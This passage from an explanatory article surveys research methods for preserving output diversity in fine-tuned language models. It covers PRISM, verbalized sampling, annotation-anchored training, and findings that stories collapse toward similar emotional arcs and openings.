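Xu and colleagues tested this more directly. For each prompt, they collected candidate answers from several teachers and chose a small set that covered as many different features as possible. For stories, the features were clusters of similar texts. Fine-tuning on these sets produced diversity scores 9 to 11 points higher than standard fine-tuning, across both models and both writing benchmarks. Quality changed by −2 to +3 points. The models weren't preference-tuned afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would survive that step.

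Their full method, PRISM, also adds random noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens in the prompt, both in training and in use. The model learns to associate different noise with different answers. The noise is meant to add variety, but it raised quality by 4 to 9 points and diversity by only 1 or 2. PRISM's answers were about as diverse as those from verbalized sampling and scored 6 to 9 points higher on quality. But PRISM requires several teachers, a new round of training and direct control over the model's input embeddings, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

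Prompting can also help produce more varied training data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists verbalized sampling among the ways to generate varied candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues found that training on synthetic data made with this method improved another model's performance in mathematics.

### Keeping pretraining's range of subjects

Springer and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond well to a request, but also teaches it the narrow range of subjects and plots in the examples, which developers often don't want. Their method, annotation-anchored training, uses short written labels to separate the two.

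During pretraining, each document follows a description of its content that lists details such as topic, domain, main action and named entities. The model therefore learns to write a description and then a matching text. During fine-tuning, each example contains a request, a description of the answer and the answer, but only the answer counts toward the training loss. In use, the model writes a description of its response before writing the response.

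Suppose a pretrained model writes three kinds of story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while the fine-tuning examples are 90% the first kind and 10% the second. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model toward 90/10/0. With annotations, the model should keep choosing among the three kinds at 50/30/20 and learn from the examples only how to write each one well.

On the "Once upon a time" stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. At best, this training lost one-sixth as much diversity as standard fine-tuning, and diversity improved with model size instead of declining.

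The main drawback is that the method begins in pretraining, so developers cannot simply apply it to a finished model. The description also makes every response longer. Leaving the descriptions out of the training loss doesn't freeze the weights that produce them, so updates from the answers could still shift what the model writes about. The experiments also stop at supervised fine-tuning. If preference tuning followed, raters' choices could narrow the range again.

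### Emotional arcs and openings

A method can preserve the differences it measures while the model's stories grow more alike in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, examined the emotional arc of stories (how their mood rises and falls) and their type of opening, which word counts and embeddings tend to miss. Variety in both collapsed even in a model trained with techniques designed to preserve diversity.

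Most embedding measures would place stories about a lighthouse keeper, a baker and an astronaut far apart, even if all three opened with the weather and moved from grief to quiet acceptance. Spreading probability evenly over texts does not prevent this sameness. If 90% of the texts that pass a reward threshold share one arc, a model that samples evenly from them will use that arc 90% of the time.

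The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that preference data implicitly favour certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this preference. If so, a diversity bonus based on vocabulary or embeddings would not remove the cause, because a model can earn the bonus by changing the characters and setting while keeping the structure that raters reward. Developers could check for this by labelling the arc and opening of many stories and calculating the entropy of the labels, as Springer and colleagues did for location and genre.
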